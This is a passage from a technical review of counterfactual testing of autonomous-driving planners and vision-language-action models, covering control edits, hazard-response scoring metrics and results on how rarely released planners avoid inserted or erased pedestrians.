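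| SimLingo | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.29) | 16% faster | 0.47 m less |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.55) | 0.3% slower | almost unchanged |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.35) | 2% slower | 0.03 m more |

The direction of the change in the dark is more worrying than its size, because three of the planners sped up and passed closer to the pedestrian. Darkness may be relevant to the plan, since a sensible driver slows down at night, but speeding up and passing closer is wrong either way. DiffusionDrive changed most. Its plans would still be shorter than the human's path even if they were 37% longer, but its safety near pedestrians depends on how short they are.

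AutoVLA shows why the ratio and the direction need to be considered separately. Its low ratio means darkening moved its plans more than twice as far as removing the pedestrian did, yet its average speed and clearance hardly changed. The movements in different scenes must have largely cancelled out, so darkening made the planner unsteady but not consistently more dangerous.

The ratio is less suitable for comparing planners, because the two edits don't reach the same share of each planner's input. Darkening changes every image a planner uses, but the removal changes only those from the front camera. For DiffusionDriveV2, the removal also changes the LiDAR data, which darkening doesn't. This could explain part of DiffusionDriveV2's higher ratio, and perhaps also why it didn't speed up.

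Darkening can also hide the pedestrian. For example, if dark clothing has a brightness of 0.2 and the wall behind it 0.3, the two differ by only about 0.02 after the edit, which is less than the typical size of the added noise. The independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 89.9% of the darkened ones. In roughly one frame in ten, the control may therefore have removed part of the hazard as well as changing the light, so the quantity I may include some response to the pedestrian. Darkening the images less, or using only frames where the detector still finds the pedestrian after darkening, would avoid this.

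### Whether the pedestrian has to outweigh the lighting

Yang and colleagues also use I as a threshold. When a scene has a darkened version, they count a response as avoidance only if the plan moves, the plan gains clearance, and F is greater than I. They reason that I is an upper limit on how far the plan moves for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

This threshold is too strict for that purpose. With a 70-degree camera, a pedestrian 8 m away fills about 1% of the image, while darkening changes almost all of it. A planner can respond properly to the pedestrian and still change its plan more when the image is darkened.

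In the earlier example, a car travels at 8 m/s with a pedestrian 15 m ahead. The planner brakes steadily for the pedestrian and holds its speed without one, so F is about 2.7 m. When the input is darkened, it brakes as hard as it can and stops after 4 m, so I is about 3.9 m. The planner overreacts to darkness but avoids the pedestrian in both cases. Its response still doesn't count as avoidance under the rule, because F is smaller than I.

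The opposite error is also possible. Developers often vary the brightness of training images so that a planner learns to ignore it. For such a planner, I may be only 0.1 m, so a badly filled patch that shifts the plan by 0.3 m would make F greater than I. The comparison with lighting would miss this error, though the other two conditions would catch most cases.

Both errors arise because the two inputs that produce F have the same lighting. The planner's sensitivity to light therefore can't have caused the difference between those two plans. Flaws in the fill, a change of seed, or a general response to disappearing objects could have caused it, so a threshold for F has to account for these.

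Theodoridis and colleagues make a similar comparison more carefully. When they hid Alpamayo 2's written reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path, the plan moved by 0.55 m, compared with 0.69 m when they changed the random noise. They still conclude that the reasoning affects the plan, because both runs in the first comparison used the same noise. They use the 0.69 m only to check whether one model is generally more sensitive than another, and state that it is not a threshold for significance.

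Which control a tester needs depends on the claim:

- The claim that lighting moves a planner more than a pedestrian does needs only F and I, and the results support it for all six planners.
- The claim that a plan changed because of the pedestrian needs a control that matches the removal in size, position and editing method. A repainted patch of road does this for the fill. Removing a pedestrian or another object of similar size that is out of the way does it for objects in general.

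Editing the pedestrian changes the plan 6 to 20 times as much as the control edit that repaints a patch, but only a quarter to a half as much as the one that darkens the scene. This suggests that the planners do respond to the pedestrian, but only slightly, and that ordinary changes in light could easily have a much larger effect.

F exceeded I in 4 to 23% of the 246 Singapore scenes, depending on the planner. This share is hard to interpret, partly because of the difference in size and partly because the recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes. The correct plan was therefore often to stay put with or without the pedestrian. In those cases F should be close to zero, and a planner that behaves perfectly would fail the comparison.

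The rule has limited influence on the main findings because most of the reaction-required cases come from replaying scenes at 4 or 8 m/s, and Yang and colleagues didn't make darkened versions at those speeds. They therefore counted avoidance in those replays without requiring F to exceed I. Adding the requirement could only have lowered the count.

### Blank images as a scale

Displacements in metres are hard to compare across planners because a 6.4-second plan can shift further than a 5-second plan, and some planners depend on their cameras more than others do. Manalu and colleagues therefore blank all the cameras and use the resulting displacement as a scale for each planner.

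| Planner and dataset | Average displacement with blank cameras | Displacement at the end of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 2.37 m | 5.78 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 2.41 m | 4.92 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 2.58 m | 6.08 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.24 m | 9.44 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.28 m | 9.26 m |

DriveLM is a set of nuScenes scenes with added questions and answers, and ORION is another VLA. On this scale, a 0.5 m response on PhysicalAI-AV is 19% of AutoVLA's reaction to losing its cameras and 15% of Alpamayo 1.5's. Manalu and colleagues apply the scale mainly to edits of the planners' written reasoning, where the control is a rewording that keeps the meaning.

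The blank-camera figure is an average, not a maximum, so individual edits can exceed it. In Panda and colleagues' tables, the largest effect of removing a single car from an image is 7.8 m, for a model closely related to the ones above. A blank image is also unlike anything in the training data, so the planner's response to it is partly arbitrary. One planner may stop and another may keep its current speed, which would change the scale without showing how well either planner uses a normal image.

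A small scale can also make a weak response look adequate. Alpamayo 1.5's planned forward movement depends far more on the record of past motion than on the cameras. Cercola and colleagues found that this also holds in 120 scenes that NVIDIA had marked as unusual, such as roadworks and dense crowds. If the cameras have so little influence on speed, the car could barely brake for a pedestrian even if the pedestrian accounted for half of that influence.

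The cameras had a much larger relative influence on sideways movement than on forward movement. Average displacement combines the two, so the scale may partly reflect steering. To test braking, it makes more sense to measure only forward movement, for both the hazard edit and the blank images, and to report the result in metres as well as a percentage.

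## Scoring the response: from plan change to avoidance

Control edits help a tester establish that the hazard changed the plan. The tester still has to find out whether the new plan is safer. Researchers score this by the gap to the hazard, by collisions, by the speed at contact, or just by how far the plan moved. These scores can rank the same two plans differently. Scoring one hypothetical encounter in all four ways shows where they differ.

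### One encounter and five responses

A car is travelling at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian standing 12 m ahead in its path. The planner plans 2.5 seconds ahead. When the pedestrian is missing from the images, the planner keeps the car at the same speed, so the blind plan covers 20 m and passes through the pedestrian's position. Because a plan is only a list of positions, it continues past the pedestrian despite the collision, which greatly affects some of the scores.

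Suppose that when the pedestrian is visible, the planner either brakes at 4, 3.5 or 2 m/s², drops at once to 7.5 m/s, or speeds up at once to 12 m/s. The front bumper is about 2 m ahead of the point the plan tracks, so the car reaches the pedestrian once a plan has covered 10 m.

The speed at that moment largely determines how badly the pedestrian is hurt. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted injuries to impact speed in 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for their sample, and an impact speed v in km/h, their formula becomes:

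risk of serious or fatal injury = 1 / (1 + exp[0.460 − 0.091 · (v − 42.79)])

| Plan | Distance covered in 2.5 s | Speed at contact | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind plan, steady 8 m/s | 20.0 m | 29 km/h | 15% |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 8.0 m | no contact | none |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s² | 9.1 m | no contact | none |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 13.8 m | 18 km/h | 6% |
| Slows to 7.5 m/s | 18.8 m | 27 km/h | 13% |
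| Speeds up to 12 m/s | 30.0 m | 43 km/h | 40% |

The percentages depend on the curve. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark of pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator, converts impact speeds with a different formula, which gives about 30% at 8 m/s and 57% at 12 m/s. But both curves rank the plans in the same order, and a good score should too. The two stops are best, gentle braking is a partial success, slowing to 7.5 m/s hardly helps, and speeding up is much worse than ignoring the pedestrian.

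### Clearance and hazard sensitivity

Yang and colleagues base their main score on clearance, which is the distance between the car's planned position and the pedestrian, minus 1.4 m for the size of both. They calculate four quantities for each plan:

- **No contact:** 1 if the clearance stays above zero throughout, and 0 otherwise.
- **Closest:** the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
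- **Delay:** the time until the clearance first drops below 1 m, as a fraction of the 2.5 seconds. It is 1 if this never happens.
- **Average:** the mean clearance over the plan, with each value capped at 10 m.

They then subtract the blind plan's values from the sighted plan's and combine the four differences into a score called hazard sensitivity, or HS:

HS = ¼ · [Δ no contact + Δ closest + Δ delay + tanh(Δ average / 1 m)]

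The tanh function maps the last difference to the range from −1 to 1, which the other three already have. HS therefore also runs from −1 to 1, and a planner that doesn't react scores 0. Yang and colleagues calculate HS only for reaction-required cases in which the car is moving at 1 m/s or more, and treat 0.15 as the minimum a planner should score. When they replaced the sighted plan with the human driver's recorded path, the average was 0.57. They offer this as a reference, not a ceiling, because the human's path also differs from the blind plan for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

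In the invented encounter, with positions every 0.1 seconds, the blind plan makes contact, so its first two values are 0. It comes within 1 m of clearance at 1.3 seconds, which gives a delay of 0.52, and its average clearance is 3.96 m. The plan that brakes at 4 m/s² scores 1 on the first three quantities and has an average clearance of 4.78 m. Its score is:

HS = ¼ · [1 + 1 + 0.48 + tanh(0.82)] = ¼ · [1 + 1 + 0.48 + 0.68] = 0.79

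That is a sensible result. The plan that speeds up to 12 m/s also makes contact, so it gains nothing on the first two quantities, and it gets close sooner, which costs it 0.16 on delay. But its average clearance is 5.82 m, or 1.86 m more than the blind plan's:

HS = ¼ · [0 + 0 − 0.16 + tanh(1.86)] = ¼ · [0 + 0 − 0.16 + 0.95] = 0.20

Driving through the pedestrian at 43 km/h thus exceeds the 0.15 threshold. The table gives results for all five plans. F is the displacement between the sighted and blind plans, and the last column contains a correction explained below.

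| Sighted plan | F | Change in average clearance | HS | Change in average clearance, counting zero after contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 4.2 m | +0.82 m | 0.79 | +1.90 m |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s² | 3.7 m | +0.33 m | 0.70 | +1.41 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 2.1 m | −0.84 m | −0.15 | +0.41 m |
| Slows to 7.5 m/s | 0.6 m | −0.16 m | −0.04 | +0.18 m |
| Speeds up to 12 m/s | 5.0 m | +1.86 m | 0.20 | −0.90 m |

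The two plans that stop score well, but the three that hit the pedestrian are ranked in reverse order. Braking at 2 m/s² cuts the injury risk from 15% to 6% but gets the lowest score.

This happens because the average clearance includes the time after the car has gone through the pedestrian. The faster plan ends 18 m beyond the pedestrian, and that distance counts as clearance up to the 10 m cap. The gently braking plan reaches the pedestrian late and ends less than 2 m beyond, so it spends most of its time close by. The cap only reduces the faster plan's gain from 2.7 m to 1.9 m.

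A simple correction is to set the clearance to zero from the first contact onwards. This puts all five plans in the right order, as the last column shows. But a plan can still raise its average clearance by speeding past a pedestrian it narrowly misses, so the closest clearance has to be reported alongside the average.

Yang and colleagues deliberately leave speed out of their four quantities, arguing that the same deceleration can be safe or unsafe depending on where the person is. That is a good argument against scoring deceleration, but it doesn't apply to contact speed, which is measured when the car reaches the person.

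HS also combines two kinds of success, preventing a collision and widening a near miss. When the blind plan would hit the pedestrian, a sighted plan that keeps well clear gains a full point on each of the first two quantities. When the blind plan would pass with 0.6 m of clearance, the first quantity can't improve because there was no collision to prevent, and the second can rise by only 0.4. Even a perfect response then scores less than 0.6. Each planner has its own blind plans, so differences between planners' averages partly reflect different mixes of collisions and near misses.

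The same paper defines a scaling score, the rank correlation between HS and the required deceleration, because a planner should respond more when the danger is greater. But HS measures how much a response helps, not how strong it is. In the most urgent cases, even full braking can't prevent contact, so an excellent planner would score high on moderate cases and low on urgent ones, and its scaling score could easily be negative. Leaving out the unavoidable cases would help, as would correlating the required deceleration with the planned reduction in speed.

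### The rule for counting avoidance

HS is an average, and a tester often wants a count of the cases in which the planner avoided the hazard. Yang and colleagues count a response as avoidance if it meets these conditions:

F ≥ 0.5 m

change in average clearance ≥ 0.5 m

F > I, where a darkened version of the scene exists

I is the plan displacement caused by darkening the images. The first condition excludes plans that barely moved, and the clearance condition is supposed to exclude plans that moved the wrong way.

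The rule classifies three of the five plans in the encounter correctly. It accepts the stop at 4 m/s² and rejects the gentle braking and the small drop in speed. But it wrongly accepts the plan that speeds up to 12 m/s and rejects the stop at 3.5 m/s².

That rejected plan is a good one, stopping with the bumper nearly a metre short of the pedestrian's centre and an HS of 0.70. Its average clearance rises by only 0.33 m because the stopped car stays near the pedestrian, while the blind plan drives away on the far side. The planner has to brake at about 3.7 m/s² to gain half a metre in this encounter. The rule therefore requires more braking than necessary, and a count based on it may exclude real stops and include cars that sped through.

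Requiring F to exceed I wouldn't catch the error, because speeding up produces the largest F of all five plans.

Either of two changes would repair the rule. The tester could count clearance as zero after contact, and the same 0.5 m threshold would then accept both stops and reject the other three plans. Or the tester could drop the average and require the sighted plan to keep a minimum distance that the blind plan doesn't. The minimum distance is easier to explain and connects directly with the definition of a reaction-required case.

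### Cases in which the plan should stay put

A planner that stops for every pedestrian in view would do very well on reaction-required cases. The tester also needs a score for cases where the blind plan already keeps at least 1 m of clearance. Yang and colleagues call theirs specificity, or SP, and average it over those cases:

SP = exp(−F / 0.5 m)

If the plan doesn't move when the pedestrian disappears, SP is 1. A displacement of 0.5 m gives an SP of 0.37, and a single case reaches the paper's threshold of 0.8 only if the plan moves by no more than 0.11 m.

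A planner that cannot detect pedestrians never changes its plan when one disappears, so its SP is a perfect 1, but its HS is 0. Neither score is very informative alone, so Yang and colleagues read the two together. The stability score of Guo and colleagues is also not very informative alone.

SP also penalises mild caution and is too lenient towards rare, large errors. If a planner slows from 8 to 7.5 m/s while passing someone standing at the kerb, F is about 0.6 m and SP is 0.29, though many driving instructors would approve of slowing there. Large errors get off lightly because the exponential can't fall below zero, however far the plan moves. A planner whose plan doesn't change in nine cases but swerves by 5 m in the tenth has an average SP of 0.90, while one whose plan moves by a harmless 10 cm in all ten cases gets only 0.82. Reporting the share of cases in which the plan moved by more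 than, say, half a metre would expose the swerve.

*HABIT* measures needless reactions in closed loop with a false-positive braking rate, the share of the car's braking events that happen when no pedestrian is crossing. This is easier to interpret than SP, since needless braking is clearly a nuisance and can cause a rear-end collision. But it shares SP's main limitation, because a planner that never brakes has no false positives, so the rate should be read alongside the injury figures.

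#### Scoring direction alone

Guo and colleagues also propose a score for whether the plan moves the right way. The tester changes something that matters, such as making the vehicle ahead brake, and decides in advance how the plan ought to change. The causal response index is then the share of cases that satisfy:

(new plan − old plan) · (expected change) > 0

The dot is the scalar product, which is positive when two changes point in broadly the same direction. If the expected change in the encounter is to fall back, all four slower plans pass and the plan that speeds up fails. This catches the error in HS and the avoidance rule.

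The index doesn't measure the size of the change, however, so slowing slightly counts as much as stopping. A planner whose plans jitter at random would move the right way in about half the cases, so the baseline is 0.5 rather than 0. The tester also has to know the right direction beforehand. If the tester expects braking and the planner instead steers safely around the pedestrian at the same speed, the planned positions hardly shift backward, and the index may count this as a failure.

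### Scoring both plans in the scene with the hazard

Theodoridis and colleagues start from outcomes instead of distances. They score both plans in the scene that contains the hazard, although the planner made the blind plan without it. For any measure M, the effect of seeing the hazard is:

ΔM = M(sighted plan, scene with hazard) − M(blind plan, scene with hazard)

The second term shows what would have happened if the planner had ignored the hazard.

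#### The change in the safe rate

Theodoridis and colleagues' main measure is the share of safe plans. On NAVSIM scenes, a plan is safe if it stays on the drivable area and causes no at-fault collision. PhysicalAI-AV has no maps, so a plan there only has to avoid at-fault collisions. To detect collisions, the researchers check whether rectangles representing the car and the other road users touch during the first four seconds of the plan.

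The rules on fault follow NAVSIM's but are stricter in places. A stopped car isn't at fault, but a moving car is at fault if it collides with a road user who is standing still. A car that is hit from behind is at fault only if it is reversing, and a car that hits someone with its front edge is always at fault. For contact along the side, the car is at fault if it touches a pedestrian or cyclist, or if it is straddling lanes or off the road. These rules matter mostly for crossing pedestrians, who may walk into a car that has correctly stopped.

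Many planners give only two positions per second. At 40 km/h, the car moves 5.6 m between them, so checking only those positions could miss a pedestrian in the gap. Theodoridis and colleagues connect the positions with straight lines and check 100 points per second of planned driving.

In the invented encounter, this measure classifies every collision correctly. Both stops turn an unsafe plan into a safe one, and the other three plans don't change whether there is a collision. But the measure scores those three the same, even though one cuts the injury risk by more than half and another more than doubles it.

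The change in the safe rate is also a net figure. If seeing the hazard prevents ten collisions and causes eight others, the rate improves by only two cases, and the planner looks unresponsive when it is erratic. Reporting the prevented and caused collisions separately avoids this mistake.

The safe rate covers everything in the scene, not just the hazard. A plan that swerves around the pedestrian but hits a parked car therefore counts as unsafe, which is right if the aim is safe driving. Theodoridis and colleagues also report a version that counts only collisions with the inserted object, to show whether the planner avoided the hazard itself.

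#### The change in contact speed

For plans that still end in a collision, Theodoridis and colleagues measure the car's speed at its first at-fault contact. The change in this speed distinguishes the three collisions in the encounter well. Braking at 2 m/s² lowers it by 11 km/h, slowing to 7.5 m/s lowers it by 1.8 km/h, and speeding up raises it by 14 km/h.

They average the change in contact speed only over pairs in which both plans collide, which can mislead. Suppose two planners each face ten scenes in which the blind plan hits somebody at 30 km/h. One planner slows to 10 km/h in every scene and still hits all ten people, so its average change is −20 km/h. The other stops in time in nine scenes and hits the tenth person at 30 km/h. The average excludes the nine scenes without a collision, so this planner's change is zero.

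The safe rate would distinguish the two planners, since it rises by 90 percentage points for the one that stops and does not rise for the one that slows. A tester could also count each avoided collision as a contact at 0 km/h and average over all ten scenes. The planner that slows would still score −20 km/h, and the one that stops would score −27 km/h.

The measure also has smaller limitations. It uses the car's own speed rather than the relative speed, so it understates the severity of a head-on collision. The sighted and blind plans may first hit different road users. The contact speed of a hard-braking plan is approximate, because the straight lines imply a constant speed between positions. A car braking at 8 m/s² loses 4 m/s in half a second, so for a planner with two positions per second, the recorded speed can be wrong by up to 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) in either direction. With ten positions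 per second, the error is a fifth as large.

#### How often the plan does not move

The third measure is the trajectory invariance rate, the share of cases in which the plan displacement stays below a threshold. Theodoridis and colleagues use thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 m. A high rate shows that the planner mostly ignores the hazard, whether or not this led to a collision.

A low rate means much less, because all five plans in the encounter count as responses, including the one that speeds up. The wider thresholds can also miss a late reaction. If a planner does nothing for three seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² during the fourth, it ends up 14 km/h slower than in the blind plan. With positions every half second, the average displacement is only 0.31 m, so the 0.5 m threshold counts this as no response. The rate is best for finding planners that don't react at all, and the small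 thresholds are the most informative for this.

### Scoring against a marked region

*ExceptionDrive* sweeps the car's outline along the sighted plan and compares it with the hazard's marked region on the ground. Let d be the smallest distance between this swept outline and the region, and m the safety margin that the task requires. The benchmark has four measures:

- **Unsafe Rate:** the share of plans whose outline enters the region.
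- **Hazard Clearance Compliance:** the average of min(d/m, 1), with 0 for plans that enter the region.
- **Hazard Proximity Response:** the average of m / (|d − m| + m), again with 0 for plans that enter the region.
- **Counterfactual Trajectory Shift:** the average plan displacement between the edited and original scenes, also split into forward and sideways parts.

Clearance Compliance is the main score. It gives partial credit, so a score of 20% can mean that a fifth of the plans kept the full margin, or that two fifths kept half of it. Dividing the score by the share of plans that stayed out of the region distinguishes these cases. The result is about 0.96 for ST-P3, one of the tested planners, and 0.57 for AutoVLA, so AutoVLA's plans keep much less of the margin even when they stay out.

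Proximity Response is harder to use. It is highest when the plan keeps exactly the required margin and falls if the plan keeps less or more. A plan that almost touches the hazard scores 0.5, and one that keeps three times the margin scores 0.33. With a margin of 1 m, the stop at 3.5 m/s² in the encounter scores 0.65, while the stop at 4 m/s², which leaves more room, scores 0.63. *ExceptionDrive* presents the metric as a measure of whether the response was proportionate and says it should not be read as a safety score. Even so, a planner that was already keeping well away for another reason would look as if it had overreacted.

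The Trajectory Shift is the same measure as the plan displacement, and it also does not account for direction. In the published results, the planner with the largest shift was not the safest.

#### Why the region needs the blind plan

The first three measures judge the sighted plan alone. To find out how much seeing the hazard contributed, the tester can score the blind plan against the same region and subtract:

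effect of seeing the hazard = Unsafe Rate(sighted plans, region) − Unsafe Rate(blind plans, region)

Theodoridis and colleagues' results show how much this correction can matter. In the NAVSIM scenes with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 52.0% of Alpamayo 2's sighted plans avoided the pedestrian, but so did 43.4% of its blind plans. Seeing the pedestrian therefore accounts for fewer than 9 percentage points of the avoidance rate.

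Subtracting doesn't show how the planner stayed out of the region. Cercola and colleagues use a similar measure, footprint intrusion, the share of sampled plans whose swept outline overlaps the obstacle's. VaVAM, a planner that works from video without ego status, had a much lower intrusion rate than Alpamayo 1.5 in the same recorded scenes. But in closed loop, the two planners collided in the same scenes at the same rate, and VaVAM left the drivable surface in most of its drives. It tended to drift sideways, which lowered its intrusion rate as avoiding the obstacle would.

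An intrusion rate can also miss a real but insufficient response. When Cercola and colleagues placed an obstacle 8 m ahead, most of Alpamayo 1.5's plans braked almost to a standstill but still overlapped it. The intrusion rate counts these plans the same as plans that continue at full speed. Cercola and colleagues therefore also report how far each plan travels before stopping, which they call forward reach, and a signed clearance that becomes negative when the outlines overlap. Signed clearance measures the depth of the overlap, but judging how hard the impact would be requires the contact speed.

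### What to report

None of these measures is enough alone, but a fairly small set of them makes up for their individual weaknesses. The tester can compute the whole set from plans already collected, without running the planner again.

| Reading | Why the tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of reaction-required cases, and how many of them braking could resolve | Rates from a handful of cases, or from impossible ones, say little about the planner |
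| Planned distance relative to the human driver's | A planner that plans short paths rarely reaches anyone |
| Plan displacement for the hazard edit and for a matched control edit, forward and sideways | A response no larger than the control may have nothing to do with the hazard |
| Collisions that seeing the hazard prevented, and collisions that it caused | A net rate can hide an erratic planner |
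| Closest clearance in the blind and sighted plans | Average clearance can rise when the car drives through the hazard |
| Contact speed in the blind and sighted plans, with 0 for no contact | Collision counts miss partial braking and dangerous acceleration |
| Share of sighted plans that leave the road or hit something else | A swerve may replace one accident with another |
| Share of cases needing no reaction in which the plan moved by more than 0.5 m | A planner that reacts to every pedestrian would otherwise look excellent |

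Counting the cases in which the planner responds is generally safer than taking the median response. If a planner stops for the pedestrian in 30% of cases and ignores the pedestrian in the rest, the median changes in clearance and speed are both zero. Those medians describe the typical case correctly but don't show that the planner can stop.

A stricter version of the avoidance rule can give a single verdict on each case. The blind plan must hit the hazard or pass closer than the required distance. The sighted plan must keep that distance, stay on the road and hit nothing else. The displacement must also exceed the planner's response to the matched control. In the encounter, both stops would pass if the required distance is 1 m of clearance and the control moves the plan by less than 3.7 m, as it should with any reasonably steady planner.

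The other three plans fail this test, but a tester should record them separately. Braking at 2 m/s² still ends in a collision, but at a lower speed, and is a sign that the planner has begun to respond. Speeding up to 12 m/s makes the collision faster, which the tester should report as a danger in its own right. The drop to 7.5 m/s moves the plan by only 0.6 m, so it has to be compared with the control. If repainting a patch of empty road moves the plan just as far, there is no reason to think that the planner was slowing down for the pedestrian.

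## What the tests have found about released planners

Three studies from 2026 tested a total of 16 released planners on edited recordings of real drives. Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians, Theodoridis and colleagues inserted pedestrians and cars, and *ExceptionDrive* inserted 21 kinds of hazard. In all three, every planner failed to avoid the hazard in most cases. But NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 hardly responded to pedestrians in one study and responded substantially in another.

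### Erasing real pedestrians

Yang and colleagues collected 787 reaction-required cases from Singapore scenes and found 15 genuine avoidances among them, or 1.9%. Most of the cases are replays at 4 or 8 m/s, for which the avoidance rule had no lighting condition.

This rule can reject a real stop, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but probably not by much. Seeing the pedestrian changed the median planned distance by at most 8 cm for any planner, and the median clearance by at most 3 cm. Medians can miss occasional stops, but collisions can be checked without relying on the rule. The table gives results for a separate set of nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore. Hazard sensitivity (HS) measures what the planner gains by seeing the pedestrian, and specificity measures how steady its plan stays when no reaction is necessary.

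| Planner | HS | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian erased | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.06 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 0.76 |
| LTF | 0.03 | 9.9% | 10.7% | 0.78 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.10 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 0.65 |
| SimLingo | 0.00 | 40.5% | 36.6% | 0.44 |
| AutoVLA | 0.02 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 0.76 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.84 |
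| Human driver's path | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Seeing the pedestrian hardly changes how often the planners collide. SimLingo and AutoVLA collide slightly more often when the pedestrian is visible. For DiffusionDrive, seeing the pedestrian prevented nine collisions and caused five. For SimLingo, it prevented 21 and caused 30. None of these differences is statistically significant.

The evidence of a real response is strongest for DiffusionDriveV2. It is the only planner whose HS is clearly above zero (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and its collision rate halves when the pedestrian appears in its input. However, the percentages for most planners are consistent with a sample of only 131 frames, in which halving the rate would mean four collisions instead of eight. The edit also changed its LiDAR data, which may partly explain why its plans changed more.

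### Three planners with different weaknesses

DiffusionDrive, AutoVLA and SimLingo all have an HS close to zero, but they would need different repairs.

DiffusionDrive's short plans keep it away from most pedestrians. Removing the pedestrian from the sensor input seldom changes the plan, but when it does, the plan made with the pedestrian present usually leaves more clearance. In the Singapore scenes where the plan changed, the median gain in clearance was 2.16 m. This suggests a weak but sensible response that is mostly unnecessary while the plans are short. If further training made the plans longer, the response would probably be too rare to protect pedestrians.

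AutoVLA plans to travel almost exactly as far as the human driver and keeps its plan fairly steady, so it looks like a normal driver when no pedestrian is in the way. When there is one, it hits the pedestrian in about a third of the 8 m/s frames, whether or not the pedestrian is visible. This failure is easy to miss because AutoVLA scores best of the six planners on resemblance to the human path.

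SimLingo covers more than twice the human's distance and changes its plan the most when no reaction is necessary. It also moves towards pedestrians in 32 cases and away from them in 13. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, and Yang and colleagues ran it on real images without further training, so its results partly reflect the difference between simulated and real images. They are a good reason not to use this version on real roads, but they don't show that its design is at fault.

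Including SimLingo also makes the planners' responses to the pedestrian look random in direction. At the recorded speeds, the pedestrian moved the plan noticeably in 121 cases, and Yang and colleagues report that 43 of these plans gained clearance and 42 lost it. SimLingo accounts for 13 of the gains and 32 of the losses. The other five planners have 30 gains and 10 losses between them, so they tend to move away from the pedestrian when they respond, though they rarely do.

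Most of these movements also happened when the planner didn't need to react. Of the 1,476 cases at recorded speed, 35 met all the conditions for avoidance, but only one was a reaction-required case. In the other 34, the planner gained distance from someone it would have cleared by at least a metre anyway.

### Inserting a person or a car into the lane

Theodoridis and colleagues tested four VLAs and two world-action models. They used edited NAVSIM scenes for the planners trained on NAVSIM data. For the two Alpamayo models, they used both those scenes and scenes from PhysicalAI-AV, which match the models' training. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of safe plans was when the planner could see the object. These results are for an object two seconds ahead, the easiest of the four distances.

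| Planner | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
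| Alpamayo 2 | PhysicalAI-AV | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

The four planners that learned from NAVSIM data gained less than 6 points for every object at every distance. When they still hit the object, having it in their sensor input lowered their contact speed by less than 2 km/h. Even the fastest car in the benchmark, at 40 km/h, could stop for an object two seconds ahead by braking at 2.8 m/s², which is within the range of comfortable braking. ReCogDrive and SimWAM gained almost nothing at speeds above 20 km/h.

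The Alpamayo models did far better but still failed more than half the time. The study's best result was for Alpamayo 1.5 on PhysicalAI-AV with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, where 62% of plans ended in an at-fault collision. Many of the failed plans did brake. With the pedestrian 1.5 seconds ahead, the average contact speed fell from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h among the pairs in which both plans collided.

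#### Plans that did not move at all

AutoVLA failed to respond to the inserted object most often. When the object was a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of its plans moved by less than 5 cm on average over four seconds. The share was 19.4% for a standing pedestrian and 17.3% for a car. These figures are for the two side cameras that AutoVLA's released code uses. With the cameras that its paper describes, the shares were 61.4%, 40.8% and 38.2%, in the same order.

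The way AutoVLA builds plans may exaggerate the difference between it and the other planners. Each plan consists of ten pieces of movement picked from a fixed set of 2,048. A slight tendency to slow down may not change any of the ten choices, so the plan can stay identical. A planner that outputs continuous positions would shift its plan by a few centimetres, which would lower its invariance rate even though the shift is too small to save a pedestrian.

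#### Why the kind of object matters

On NAVSIM, nearly all the planners responded least to crossing pedestrians, more to standing pedestrians and most to cars. This order probably reflects what human drivers do in the recordings, since they often stop behind stationary cars in queues but rarely encounter someone standing in the middle of a lane. A car also fills more of the image.

On PhysicalAI-AV, by contrast, both Alpamayo models gained more from seeing a crossing pedestrian than from seeing a car when the object was at least 1.5 seconds ahead. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the models treat cars ahead as moving, since the models' written reasoning seldom described the inserted car as stationary. Gentle braking is also enough to avoid a crossing pedestrian more often than a stationary car.

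That would also explain why Alpamayo 2, the newer model, did about as well as Alpamayo 1.5 with crossing pedestrians but worse with standing ones. A standing pedestrian requires a full stop, and Alpamayo 2 brakes less. By the last half second of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 13.0 km/h slower than in its blind plan, and Alpamayo 2 was only 7.7 km/h slower.

### A wider range of hazards

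*ExceptionDrive* covers far more situations. It tested seven planners on its edited scenes, and the table shows how often their plans entered the hazard's marked region (Unsafe Rate) and how well they kept the required margin (Clearance Compliance).

| Planner | Unsafe Rate | Clearance Compliance | Average plan shift | Forward part | Sideways part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m | 1.55 m | 0.24 m |
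| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m | 1.86 m | 0.70 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m | 1.61 m | 0.23 m |
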